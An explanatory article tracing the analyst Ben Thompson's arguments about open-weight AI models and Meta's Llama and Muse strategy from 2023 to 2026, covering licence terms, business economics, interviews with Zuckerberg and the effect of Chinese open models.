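# Ben Thompson on open-weight models and Meta's Llama strategy

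## Who is Ben Thompson, and what is an open-weight model?

Ben Thompson is an American analyst who writes Stratechery, a newsletter on the business strategy of technology companies. Since 2023 he has taken a side in the AI industry's long-running argument over whether a company that trains a large AI model should let anyone download it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did so with its Llama models between 2023 and 2025. Thompson argued that Meta had sound commercial reasons for this. He also argued that governments should not restrict downloadable models based on claims by the leading labs that sell models people can't download.

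An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or a paid interface. Frontier labs, the companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build the most capable models, make most of their money from closed ones.

### Stratechery and its readers

Thompson came to AI from business strategy. The *About* page of his site, Stratechery, lists an internship at Apple, jobs at Microsoft and Automattic (the company behind WordPress.com), and an MBA. He started the site in 2013 and has made his living from it since 2014, for many of those years from Taiwan. The weekly Articles are free, but subscribers pay for three Updates a week, so some of his arguments reached paying readers long before anyone else. For example, he predicted the release of Llama 2 in a May 2023 Update and quoted the passage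 in a free Article almost a year later.

In *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*, from January 2026, Thompson recalled investors telling him that his paid newsletter, Stratechery, would not work on the internet. He had a thousand subscribers after six months and now talks of tens of thousands of people reading the same piece. According to the business podcast Acquired, the newsletter company Substack pitched itself to its first investors as "Stratechery-in-a-box".

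Thompson told Collison that Stratechery is widely read in Washington, where people sometimes call him to ask his opinion and sometimes to shout at him. There is some outside evidence of this readership, as Equitable Growth, an economic policy think tank in Washington, recommended one of his essays on internet companies in its *Must-Read* series.

Thompson also interviews the executives whose companies he analyses. Stratechery published interviews with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg in 2025 and Microsoft's Satya Nadella in June 2026. The interviews are useful, but readers need to distinguish an executive's pitch from Thompson's own conclusions.

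Thompson's policy has been to hold no shares in individual companies he writes about and to take no consulting or speaking fees from them. The one exception now is Stripe, the payments company whose president is the same John Collison. Thompson (2026), in *Presented by Stripe*, announced on October 21 that Stripe had become his exclusive sponsor and said he made no claim to objectivity about it. Stripe has a commerce partnership with OpenAI, so the conflict has some bearing on AI, but the sponsorship began more than three years after he first defended Meta's policy.

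### Aggregation Theory and cheap complements

In *Aggregation Theory*, the 2015 Stratechery article that set out his best-known idea, Thompson divided consumer markets into suppliers, distributors and consumers, and asked which of them makes the outsize profit. Before the internet, it was usually the distributor. A printed newspaper was the main way to get written news to people in a city, so it could employ the writers, bundle their articles and sell advertising around them.

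Then the cost of delivery fell to nothing. When distribution is free, power goes to the firm that controls demand, which in this case was Google. Readers could open any article from any publisher, but finding a good one was hard, so they started their search at Google. Publishers had to accept Google's terms for appearing in the results, and the advertising money followed the readers.

Stratechery's *Defining Aggregators* (2017) limits Thompson's theory to companies that meet three conditions, so it doesn't cover every large internet company. An aggregator deals directly with its users and pays nothing extra to serve one more of them. Its users also attract suppliers, who attract more users, so each new customer costs less to win than the last. Thompson counted only Facebook and Google as "Super-Aggregators", because they also bring in advertisers at no added cost. Amazon's own retail business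 fails the second condition because it has to pay for warehouses. When a critic named Wu raised Amazon as a counterexample, Thompson answered on Stratechery that he agreed and had already excluded it.

It is unsettled how well the theory applies to AI. When Collison asked Thompson about this in January 2026, Thompson's answer began "TBD, to a certain extent". The second condition is one obvious difficulty, because inference (running a trained model to produce an answer) uses costly computing power every time, whereas one more Google search costs next to nothing.

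The other idea, the complement, is older and comes from general economics. A complement is a product that raises demand for another. People in the software business tend to know the idea from *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay by the programmer Joel Spolsky on his blog, Joel on Software. When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people go and need hotel rooms, so a hotel owner should want cheap flights.

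Spolsky argued that clever companies try to make this happen. When Microsoft licensed its operating system to IBM for the first PC, it took care not to make the licence exclusive. It could then sell the same system to Compaq and hundreds of other firms making copies of IBM's machine. Competition among those firms turned the PC into a commodity, a good that is much the same whoever supplies it, and margins became thin. As PCs got cheaper, people bought more of them, and nearly every one needed an operating system from Microsoft.

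The strategy works only if the firm still owns something scarce once the complement is cheap. Spolsky's cautionary example was Sun Microsystems, which sold hardware but supported free software and promoted Java, which let programs run on anyone's hardware. Sun was helping to turn both software and hardware into commodities, and Spolsky asked what it would have left to charge for.

Thompson's case for Llama combines the two ideas. In it, Meta is the firm with the users, and AI models are one of the things it wants to be cheap.

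### What a downloaded model allows

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values, and a fairly ordinary program then combines them with a user's text to compute a reply. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

With an open-weight model, a hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines, so that no patient record or client file leaves the building. A company can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the company's own examples to suit a particular job. The downloaded copy keeps working unchanged even if the developer raises its prices, drops the product or decides to make its next model closed. The developer of a closed model can alter or retire it at any time, and its customers have no copy to fall back on.

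*Llama 3.1 and the "Path Forward"*, a July 2024 Hyperdimensional article by the policy analyst Dean Ball, describes two more advantages of open-weight models. Any cloud provider can host an open-weight model, so providers have to compete on price, whereas one company sets the price of a closed model. Researchers can also study an open-weight model's internals, which a closed model's interface hides.

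Some of these gains were slow to arrive, even though anyone could download the model for free. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert looked at release-day prices for Meta's largest Llama in Interconnects' *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta’s AI strategy, and the new, open frontier model*. Hosting companies were charging $3 to $9 per million input tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), while OpenAI charged $5 for GPT-4o. He expected organisations that already owned the chips to run it for much less. Even a compressed version took up a server with eight of Nvidia's data-centre processors, so few people could run it at home.

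A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control of the model. The owner of a closed model can monitor how people use it, block a customer who is writing malware, fix a fault for everyone overnight, or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this to copies that other people hold. It can publish a better version, but it cannot make anyone switch or recall the old one. Users can also fine-tune the model to remove the refusals the developer trained in. Advocates and opponents of open weights agree on these facts but disagree about how much they matter, which depends on what the model can do.

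### Llama from February 2023 to July 2024

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, for academic researchers. In *Llama/Unix*, Rickard compared this with the early history of Unix, an operating system that AT&T's Bell Labs gave to institutions that asked for it. Llama 2 followed on July 18, 2023, and businesses could use it too. Llama 3 came out in April 2024.

On July 23, 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 in three sizes, the largest with 405 billion parameters, and Zuckerberg published a letter defending Meta's open-weight approach. This release was the high point of the Llama series. Lambert judged the 405B model "directly in the ballpark" of GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3, and thought it was the first open release that could fairly be compared with frontier models. Ball wrote that it rivalled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in some cases beat them.

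Both men favoured open models, and both wrote within days of the release, relying on Meta's published scores and some quick trials of their own. Still, they agreed on the main point, and Ball, who had argued for open models but hadn't cared to use one day to day, now found one he was happy with. Every model in the comparison is now long out of date, and Meta's position slipped with Llama 4 in 2025.

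### The licence, and why Llama is not open source

Zuckerberg called Llama "open source" throughout. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of the term, objected from Llama 2 onwards. An open-source licence may not discriminate against any person, group or field of activity, but Llama's licence restricts both who can use the models and what they can use them for. OSI's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* described Meta's offering as "resources available to some users under some conditions". OSI's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* repeated the complaint about the third generation and pointed to a newer clause that shut out people in the European Union.

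Llama differs from ordinary open-source software in a second way, unrelated to its licence. With open-source software, a programmer gets the source code and can rebuild the product from it. The nearest equivalent for a language model would include the training data, but Meta disclosed little more about Llama 3.1's data than that it was "publicly available". Lambert thought the result was closer to freeware, which costs nothing but which users cannot rebuild. Thompson also drew the distinction in Stratechery's *Meta and Open*, from April 2024, where he called Llama 3 open source and then corrected himself: "perhaps more accurately, open weights".

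The best-known term of the licence applies to very large companies. If a company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the release, it must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may grant or refuse "in its sole discretion". This is a requirement to ask, though people often describe it as a ban. Users are counted only once, as of the release date, so a start-up that later grows past 700 million keeps its rights to that version. Fortune (2023) reported the term on the day Llama 2 launched, and Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 still included it. According to Thompson, the practical effect is that hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, need Meta's permission before they can sell Llama as a managed service.

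Until July 2024, another clause probably mattered more to developers. It barred them from using Llama's output to improve any other large language model, which ruled out distillation (training one model on another's answers) unless the second model was also a Llama. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) compares the two licenses and shows that Meta removed this clause from the later one. Under the new license, developers may train any model on Llama's output, but if they distribute that model, its name must begin with "Llama". Lambert read this naming rule as an attempt to bring the whole open-model community's work under Meta's brand.

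Users must also follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which is hard to enforce because a developer loses control of any model it releases openly. Meta can sue a company that breaks the terms, and a large company with lawyers will probably comply. But Meta has very little recourse against an anonymous user with a copy of the file.

### Thompson's view of AI risk

Most of Thompson's writing on AI is about how it will affect companies. In *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* (Stratechery, June 2025), he asked whether AI would strengthen or undermine the existing business of each of Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. He first noted that this analysis would be pointless if AI "simply obsoletes everything", including work and perhaps life itself.

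Thompson thought the probability of the most dire predictions about AI was "quite low". He attributed this, half apologetically, to his limited imagination or his appreciation of the human condition. He also thought that people who dismiss AI as nothing but hype were "missing the boat", and that the changes over ten years could be much larger than those over two.

He attached no number to "quite low" and gave no argument for it, so it is best read as an expression of temperament, but much still depends on it. Ball observed on Hyperdimensional that people often disagree about open models because they expect AI to become different things. Some expect another layer of computing, spread through countless products, while others expect a single superintelligence that controls much of the world's economic activity. Thompson's company-by-company method assumes something like the first outcome. A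 reader who expects the second will be far more worried about a model that nobody can recall, and an analysis of Meta's business model gives that reader no reason to worry less.

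## Why did Thompson think it made sense for Meta to give Llama away?

Meta makes nearly all its money from ads on Facebook, Instagram and its other apps, so it could publish Llama and lose hardly any revenue. If OpenAI published its best model, it would be giving away what its customers pay for.

Giving Llama away cost Meta little, and Thompson thought the company also stood to gain from it. His fullest explanation is in *Meta and Open*, an Article he published in April 2024, a week after Llama 3 came out.

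### A canvas for other people's content

Thompson started by asking what market Meta competes in. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, had called it "personal social networking", a category that left out TikTok and YouTube. Thompson pointed out on Stratechery that people use many of these services. In one chart, the percentages of people using each service added up to 372. But people can't spend the same hour on both TikTok and Instagram, so he concluded that these companies compete for time and attention.

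He then asked why Meta gets so much of both, and decided that its real advantage was the attention it already had. He thought friendships were merely how Meta had first gathered that attention. Facebook's managers had believed for years that the advantage was its network of friends, and their success against Snapchat seemed to prove it. Instagram copied Snapchat's Stories feature in 2016, offered it to 500 million existing users, and stopped Snapchat's growth. But then TikTok won a huge audience with videos by strangers, which an algorithm picked for each viewer, and Instagram copied that just as successfully.

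A company in this position wants as much good content as it can get, and doesn't much mind who makes it or how. Thompson had already applied this to AI in May 2023, in Stratechery's *Meta Open Sources Another AI Model*. He wrote that Meta "sells a canvas" on which users put their own content and look at other people's. If free models make it cheap to produce pictures, videos and posts, people will produce more of them, and Meta's apps are the obvious place to publish them. Tools for making content are a complement to the attention Meta sells, so Meta wants them to cost as little as possible.

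Meta therefore doesn't need the best models. Its business, Thompson wrote, depends "simply on the world having a lot of them". A cloud company, by contrast, has to persuade business customers that its model beats the others, so small differences in quality matter a great deal to it. In 2024 Thompson added, more precisely, that Meta would achieve its goals in AI as long as a closed model didn't win.

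The argument fits some models better than it fits Llama. Thompson wrote the 2023 passage after Meta released ImageBind, a research model that linked text, images, sound and other data, and he was discussing "content creation models" in general. Llama produces text, but Instagram posts are mainly photos and video. Content that is cheap to make also helps TikTok and YouTube, and Thompson didn't estimate how much of it would go to Meta.

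In *Meta and Open*, Thompson described the 2023 passage as predicting the release of Llama 2, which came about two months later. The original wording is more cautious. Thompson identified a motive for a release, but he wrote only about what would happen "if Meta were to open source" such models, and he didn't mention Llama 2. Meta had just made four AI releases in a few months under four different licences. These included the first Llama, which someone with access had leaked. Thompson thought Meta could sense an opportunity but wasn't yet sure how to take it.

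Thompson expected Apple to gain most from free models because it could run them on the chips in its own devices. He thought Meta would benefit in turn, since iPhone owners would post the results on Facebook and Instagram. He expected Amazon to gain by hosting the models on its cloud, but thought this would help Meta less and might help Meta's future competitors. He suggested a licence like the one MongoDB, a database company, used to stop the largest cloud companies from taking its business. Llama 2's licence had much the same effect because it included a special rule for very large companies.

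### Open Compute and Android

Thompson thought the best comparison for Llama was the Open Compute Project, which Facebook started in 2011. Google had already made its data centres much cheaper by using ordinary hardware and controlling it with its own software. Facebook was too small to copy this, so it published the designs of its servers and network switches for other companies to use. As more companies ordered equipment of the same design, manufacturers made it in larger volumes and the price fell for everyone, including Facebook. Thompson had admired the plan for years. Stratechery's *Open Source* page lists an Update from when Google joined the project, in which he called the plan "brilliant".

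Thompson quoted at length from an interview in which Zuckerberg made the same comparison. Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Open Compute had saved Meta billions of dollars, and that Llama might do the same if outsiders worked out how to run models more cheaply. He expected Meta to spend "tens, or a hundred billion dollars or more" on AI over time. A 10% saving on $100 billion would be $10 billion.

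The 10% was only an illustration. Meta's gain from openness also wouldn't include improvements that outsiders would have made anyway, for instance by working on other companies' open models. If half of the saving would have come regardless, releasing Llama would be worth $5 billion on the larger budget, which is still a lot of money, and Meta would give up almost no sales to get it.

The other comparison was with Android, the operating system that Google gives phone makers for free. Thompson took his explanation from a 2011 blog post by the venture capitalist Bill Gurley. Google's profits come from search advertising, and Gurley argued that it would give away "any layer that lives between themselves and the consumer" so that no other company could get in the way. Thompson noted that Apple owns that layer on its own devices, and that Google pays it about $20 billion a year to be the default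 search engine there, even though iPhones make up only about 30% of the world's smartphones. He thought Google would have to pay much more in total without Android.

Not having its own phone operating system has hurt Meta. Zuckerberg complained to Patel that Apple takes a share of Meta's revenue and sometimes forbids a feature. He didn't want a handful of companies with closed AI models to have the same power.

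This is a good reason for Meta to build a model, but a private one would protect the company just as well. Publishing the model helps only if it stops a closed rival from becoming the standard that everyone else builds on. Google also used Android to promote its search business by requiring phone makers that wanted its app store to install its search app, whereas a developer can use Llama without sending anyone to Facebook.

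Thompson ended the article by noting that Meta used "open" in several senses. Meta licensed its headset software to other manufacturers, published the specifications for its data-centre designs, released Llama's weights, and made programming tools such as PyTorch true open source. He thought Meta would be open wherever openness made its investment go further, improved the result or handicapped a competitor, and he saw no "philosophical stand" in this.

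Some doubters said Meta had come late to AI and was trying to open up the field with a free model, according to AFP's article *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (The Star, 2024). A line on Stratechery's *Meta* page reads like a reply to them: "This isn't desperation: it's smart strategy." The two views overlap, since Thompson himself says Facebook opened its server designs because it was behind Google.

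The Diff, a business newsletter, noted that Meta happened to have bought more processors than it needed to recommend Reels, its short videos, and used the spare ones to train models. That helps explain how Meta was able to train Llama, but not why it published it.

### Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024

Three months later Zuckerberg made the case himself in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", the letter he published with Llama 3.1. He began with Linux, the free operating system. Large computer companies once sold their own closed versions of Unix, and it was hard to imagine that anything else could be as advanced. Linux attracted developers at first because it was cheap and they could change it, and over time it became more capable and more secure than its closed rivals. Zuckerberg expected AI to "develop in a similar way", the Columbia Journalism Review reported.

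He stressed that developers who have their own copy of a model avoid being locked in to a provider. Zuckerberg said that running the largest Llama 3.1 model on their own machines costs developers about half as much as using GPT-4o.

He was just as direct about Meta's interests. He described working under Apple's rules as one of his formative experiences and said Meta must never depend on a competitor's AI in that way. He also argued that Llama would fall behind if only Meta used it, because nobody else would build tools or adapt chips for it. He thought Meta would give up little of an advantage by releasing Llama, because he expected competition to be so close that no model would be far ahead for long.

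John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, was unimpressed by the complaint about Apple. Gruber (2024) asked which innovations Apple had blocked, and why Meta hadn't released them on Android, which is much more open.

In the rest of the letter, Zuckerberg wrote that open models would spread the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also thought they would cause fewer accidents because more people could inspect them. He thought large institutions could guard against deliberate misuse if they had better AI than small bad actors, and that this was more likely if AI was widely available. Many safety researchers dispute this.

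Zuckerberg rejected calls to close American models to keep them from China, arguing that this wouldn't work because a model fits on a thumb drive and China is good at espionage. He said closing them would mostly deprive universities, start-ups and small businesses. The letter appeared during a wider argument about regulation. According to Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, some advocates of open source feared that US rules would leave AI to a tiny cartel, and Zuckerberg had reached a similar conclusion.

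Lambert, writing on Interconnects, agreed with much of the letter but thought Zuckerberg was trying to "oversell" Meta's part in the story. The comparison with Linux oversells it because Meta alone trained and paid for Llama and could stop whenever it chose. Programmers at many companies write Linux, so it would survive if any one of them left.

Zuckerberg's business reasons are nearly the same as those Thompson had given in April. His claims about power and safety sound much more like the philosophical stand that Thompson said Meta wasn't taking. Since Zuckerberg had reasons of both principle and profit to favour openness in July 2024, we can't tell from the letter which mattered more to him. A year later, Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that Zuckerberg had cited the risks of more advanced AI and written of the need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source".

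Thompson responded to the letter that week in an Update titled "Llama 3.1; Zuckerberg on Open Source AI; Kamala Harris, Europe, and Tech Innovation". He also discussed it on his podcast, in Sharp Tech's *Llama 3.1 and Zuckerberg’s Open Approach* (2024), which came out on July 25 with a free 13-minute preview. The Update and the full episode are for subscribers, and the public listings give only the topics, so his verdict on the letter is not publicly available.

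### What did Llama earn?

Thompson questioned Zuckerberg about all this at Meta's headquarters on April 28, 2025, the day before LlamaCon, a new Meta conference for developers. He had interviewed Zuckerberg in October 2021, when the company took the name Meta, and again in October 2022, but both interviews took place before the first Llama came out.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, Thompson began his question about open source by saying he was "really quite grateful" for Meta's policy, which he thought had "opened up the floodgates" for widely available models. He thought the earlier reluctance to release them was perhaps well-intentioned but misplaced.

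Thompson then raised a problem with his favourite comparison, Open Compute. Manufacturers built to Meta's designs, and Meta bought cheaper equipment. He asked what the equivalent benefit was for Llama, and whether it was just branding or the goodwill of researchers.

Zuckerberg answered that the decision to open source was "downstream from the decision to build it". Meta trained Llama because it wanted a model suited to its own products, and he named four ways for those products to make money:

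- AI would produce and target advertisements, so that a business need only state its goal and its budget.
- Better recommendations, and content made with AI, would keep people in the apps for longer.
- Small businesses would use AI agents to answer customers and make sales on WhatsApp and Meta's other messaging services.
- New products would bring in money of their own, chiefly the Meta AI assistant, which about a billion people used each month.

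He said that success in two or three of these would cover even the massive cost of training. This fits Thompson's point that Meta doesn't depend on selling models for its income. But none of the four requires anyone outside Meta to use Llama, so they are reasons to build it but not to give it away.

Another part of the answer contradicts Thompson's argument that Meta didn't need the best models. Zuckerberg asked whether Meta could stay six months behind the leaders, and said he believed that over time "you want to be at the frontier". If Meta does need the best models, it has to spend far more on each one, and it gives more away by publishing them.

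Zuckerberg's forecast for the feeds was close to Thompson's idea of the canvas. He said that people first saw posts from their friends, then videos from professional creators, and would next see an explosion of content made by AI. But Meta could offer tools for making this content inside its own apps without publishing any weights. Thompson remarked that during a recent craze for using OpenAI's image generator to redraw pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, the pictures had all ended up on social media. Meta's apps could therefore gain content from a closed model that a competitor had paid to build.

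Thompson got clearer support when he and Zuckerberg discussed the Llama API, a paid interface that Meta was about to launch. Zuckerberg said Meta was not trying to build a big business with it. When Llama 4 came out earlier that month, several hosting companies had set it up with bugs, so many people's first tests of the model went badly. Developers had also complained since Llama 3 that they couldn't tell which hosts were running compressed versions. Meta would therefore offer a plain version that worked as intended, at roughly its own cost of capital. Thompson doubted that such a cheap service would stay small, and asked what would happen if one customer became enormous. Zuckerberg said they hadn't thought that through much.

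He explained that Meta had never sold its computing power as a business because an extra processor had always earned the company more when it improved the feeds or the advertising. Thompson replied that he had defended Meta's lack of a paid interface "for that very reason". Open weights suit a company in this position because other people can run Llama on processors that Meta doesn't have to supply.

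Only one of Zuckerberg's answers explained how releasing Llama would itself make or save Meta money. He said that the more developers use Llama, the more Nvidia adapts its products to run it well, which lowers Meta's costs too. Open Compute worked the same way, but Zuckerberg gave no figure for the savings. They would also last only while Llama stayed popular, and he had mentioned earlier in the interview that developers could now choose DeepSeek and other open models from China.

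Thompson also asked about a rumour that Meta wanted other companies to share the cost of training. Zuckerberg said Meta had talked to some, but "so far it hasn't come together". Companies he had expected to save money by adopting Llama as a common standard had started to train their own models instead.

This is where Llama differs most from Open Compute. Many companies can use the same server design, but Zuckerberg said AI developers were starting to specialise. He wanted Llama tuned to Meta's products, even if that meant leaving out things outside developers cared about. Many different models were being developed, as Thompson had hoped, but other companies weren't helping Meta pay for Llama. Zuckerberg told Thompson that his financial plans assumed Meta would pay for all of Llama's training.

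## How did Thompson's view change after Meta turned away from Llama?

Llama was already in trouble when Thompson thanked Zuckerberg for its openness in April 2025. Meta had released Llama 4 earlier that month, and by June Thompson had described an "apparent five alarm fire" at the company.

### Llama 4 and the hiring spree

In Stratechery's June 2025 review of the five biggest technology companies, Thompson called Llama 4 "disappointing" and, in at least one case, "deceptive". "Deceptive" probably refers to Meta's use of a leaderboard that ranks AI models. Thompson quoted a Wall Street Journal report that critics had accused Meta of gaming the leaderboard to make a new model look better than it was. Meta had also postponed its largest model, Behemoth. More than a year later, *Meta's Open Weight Whiplash*, by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, noted that Behemoth had never appeared publicly.

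Zuckerberg responded by personally emailing and messaging hundreds of researchers. He offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars and planned a lab of about 50 people to build "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Some of those who turned him down found the goal vague. Bringing in Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI cost $14.3 billion, according to the newsletter Analytics Drift. VentureBeat reported that by the end of July Zuckerberg was writing that superintelligence was "now in sight". He also said then that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

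Thompson took the spending spree as a sign that he had misjudged Meta. He had assumed that Meta was in a similar position to Apple, whose main business AI didn't threaten. Now he thought the risks to Meta were "probably bigger than I appreciated". Chatbots were taking up more and more of the attention that Meta sells. Even people who chose Meta's own chatbot would spend less time on the feeds and videos where Meta knows how to sell ads. But he still expected AI to improve those ads and make the feeds more personal.

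Thompson also worried that Meta seemed to "lack direction". He had come away from the interview feeling that he had more ideas than Zuckerberg about what generative AI could do for Meta's business. But he was impressed that Zuckerberg had implicitly admitted the problem by bringing in new leaders.

Thompson didn't blame openness for any of this. Even after Llama's worst release, he suggested in the same article that Microsoft "consider helping fund Llama" so that the company wouldn't depend entirely on OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He made the suggestion weeks after Zuckerberg told him that Meta's talks about sharing the cost hadn't produced an agreement.

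### A closed Muse

Meta released Muse Spark, the new lab's first model, in April 2026 but did not publish the weights. AI the News That's Fit to Prompt's *Meta unveils Muse Spark in strategic pivot to closed models* (2026) described this as a sharp break with Meta's past. People could use the model through Meta's assistant, and a few partners got a private preview of the API. Meta also raised the possibility of open releases later, according to AllMind's summary of the announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark*.

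Within days of Muse Spark's launch, Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* that the model wasn't state of the art but was "in the game", and that Zuckerberg had "made the right call" in rebuilding Meta's AI work from the ground up. He didn't attack the closed launch, but he argued that Meta "should open source Muse, just like they did Llama".

In 2024 Thompson had stressed cheap content for Meta's apps and lower running costs. In 2026 he gave a new reason, based on the shortage of computing power. A processor that serves one customer can't serve another at the same moment, so the real cost of serving anyone is the money a company could have made from someone else. Microsoft, for example, had kept for its own products some of the processors that came online over two quarters. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, had just said that growth in Azure, its cloud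 business, would have topped 40% if Azure had received all of them.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have to choose between using their processors for businesses and using them for free users. Businesses pay well for AI agents that write code, so a processor answering a free user's question could be earning much more. Meta had no cloud or business-software division that needed processors, and it already had advertising to pay for free users. Thompson argued that a free frontier model from Meta would hurt the other frontier labs most, by weakening their pricing power and giving them more competition for processors. They would then find it even harder to keep serving consumers, and would leave that market to Meta.

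This argument has two problems. Thompson was writing about "a frontier model", and by his own account Muse Spark wasn't quite one. Also, if free models push down the prices that businesses pay, OpenAI gives up less money when it serves consumers instead. That would make consumers more attractive to OpenAI, which is the opposite of what Thompson predicted. He could still be right if the labs lose so much profit that they can't afford to offer a free product.

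In July, Meta began selling a new version, Muse Spark 1.1, through its Meta Model API. Zuckerberg announced it on X as a strong coding model at "a very low price". In *Meta and Its Messaging Problem* (2026), an episode of Sharp Tech, the podcast he hosts with Andrew Sharp, Thompson said it made "total sense" for Meta to build a coding model. Meta writes a great deal of code and was reportedly Anthropic's biggest customer, at billions of dollars a year. But he thought it was "asinine" for Meta to present itself as a coding company. He called Llama's second and third generations "quite solid for what they were" and said something "totally went off the rails" with the fourth. One cause he mentioned was that many of Llama's developers had left to found Mistral, a French AI company.

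That week, in *A Script for Mark Zuckerberg*, Thompson had written the speech he wished Zuckerberg would give to investors. The imaginary Zuckerberg defends Meta's spending on AI almost entirely by talking about advertising. He says AI already helps Meta choose ads and videos for each user, and in time it will write the ads, predict which ones people want to see, and turn any object in a picture into something an advertiser can bid on. He also says Meta has to build its own models because depending on another company's models has proved risky.

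In his script, Thompson had Zuckerberg confess to three mistakes: trying to turn Facebook into a platform for other companies' software, spending a fortune on virtual reality, and failing to notice that Facebook had become entertainment. Thompson didn't mention Llama, Muse or open weights anywhere in the script, although he had told Meta to open Muse three months earlier. A reader could take his complaint about platforms as a criticism of Llama too, since Zuckerberg had wanted developers everywhere to build on it, but Thompson didn't make that connection.

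Thompson did change his advice about computing power. In 2025 he had defended Meta for keeping its processors to itself. In the script, Meta rents some of them out for short periods, with the right to take them back. He still wanted each processor to go where it earned most. From the rent, Meta's managers would learn how much a project had to earn to justify its processors, which he called a "forcing function" in Sharp Tech's *Meta's Maddening Messaging* (2026).

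His opinion of Meta shifted over the following months. Stratechery's summary of his August 3 Update called the company's earnings "a bit disappointing" and its promises about AI products "more disconcerting". According to Stratechery, he thought in late September that Meta could win the market for consumer agents but that going after business customers was "a big mistake". By October 28, he was crediting Zuckerberg with "delivering on his promise", again according to Stratechery.

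### What a free model still costs

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model not far behind the best American ones. The release shook markets and started a debate about whether OpenAI and Anthropic could keep charging for their models when people could download a comparable one. Four days later, in the Stratechery article *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Thompson argued that the reaction was overblown.

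He began with two kinds of cost. A company that spends $1 million on research has spent that amount whether it sells $100,000 or $100 million of its product. The cost of inference grows with sales. If it takes 50 cents of computing to earn a dollar, $100 million in revenue costs $50 million to serve. A company that downloads Kimi saves the research money but still has to pay for inference.

Thompson then considered what AI customers are buying. Tokens aren't a commodity, because one model may need far more of them than another to reach the same answer. But a correct answer is worth the same whichever model produced it. Several models can already build a simple business app, for example, so he thought AI for many routine jobs was quickly becoming a commodity. Companies that sell a commodity have to charge about the same price, so the ones with the lowest costs make the profits.

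He illustrated this with three suppliers, A, B and C, each able to make ten units. Customers want 25 units at a price of $20. A and B can make only 20 between them, so C's output is needed too, and the price has to cover C's costs.

| Supplier | Cost per unit | Units sold at $20 | Profit per unit | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 10 | $10 | $100 |
| B | $15 | 10 | $5 | $50 |
| C | $20 | 5 | $0 | $0 |

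C sells only five units because A and B can undercut it slightly. It earns nothing to cover its research or the debt on its equipment, so Thompson expected it to go bankrupt.

The example so far covers only the cost of making each unit. Suppose each supplier must also spend $60 to develop a model. A then makes $40, B loses $10 and C loses $60. If B and C can download an equally good model instead, B makes $50 and C breaks even. Free weights keep B and C in business, and without them the price would rise, even though the weights don't make any unit cheaper to produce.

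The same numbers show why a frontier lab might worry. If companies could meet all demand by running the free model at a cost of $15 a unit, the price would fall to $15. A would then make only $50 on its ten units, less than it spent on research. It could recover by selling 20 units and making $100. Thompson expected something like this. He thought inference sales would grow much faster than training costs, so the labs could charge less and "make it up in volume".

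He made a similar point about the prices of real models. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's Sol cost $30. If Sol needs a million output tokens for a job and Kimi needs two million, the output costs $30 either way. Kimi would keep a small advantage on input tokens, at $3 per million against $5. Thompson cited reports that Kimi used "significantly more" tokens than Sol, but he didn't say how many more. If it used 50% more, its output would still cost 25% less.

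He also doubted that Kimi was really cheaper to run. OpenAI and Anthropic had more demand than their processors could serve, so they could charge far more than their costs, which made competitors' prices look low. He thought the two labs probably had among the lowest costs for frontier-quality work, because their models needed fewer tokens and they had enough requests to keep their processors busy. They also reached each level of ability months before anyone else, and used that time and their own best models to make it cheaper to provide.

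Thompson gave no figures for what any lab spends on inference, so his claim is an informed guess. It is also hard to reconcile with the hope behind the Open Compute comparison, that outsiders would find cheaper ways to run an open model. Many companies host Kimi and compete to run it efficiently, and Thompson didn't explain why they would do worse than one lab working alone.

Thompson's account of costs also changed. In April he argued that the extra cost of serving one more AI user hardly mattered, because companies that own processors will run them all day anyway. In July he wrote that "marginal costs are back in a big way". Thompson didn't comment on the difference, but the two statements are easier to reconcile if the April one is about processors a company has already bought and the July one is about how many it needs to buy.

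Thompson's support for open weights didn't change. He wrote in the same July article that they are "good for innovation", and he explained China's enthusiasm for them the way he had once explained Meta's. China leads in manufacturing and robotics, so it gains when AI, which complements both, is cheap. But he became more confident about the closed labs. In 2024 he had thought Meta would get what it wanted as long as a closed model didn't win. He now expected the closed labs to prosper even with good free models available, because customers would still pay whoever supplied answers most cheaply.

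### Open again, in part

Zuckerberg returned to the subject on August 10, 2026, in an essay of about 6,500 words. He told Axios, in *Zuckerberg* (2026), that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any specific danger others were discussing. He wrote that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, so large institutions will gain power over individuals if those labs lead. He also wanted the US to lower its barriers to open models so that they could compete with China's, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

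The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer, under a "permissive" licence (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). Zuckerberg promised to release the weights of a larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks. He also said that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check that each release met them.

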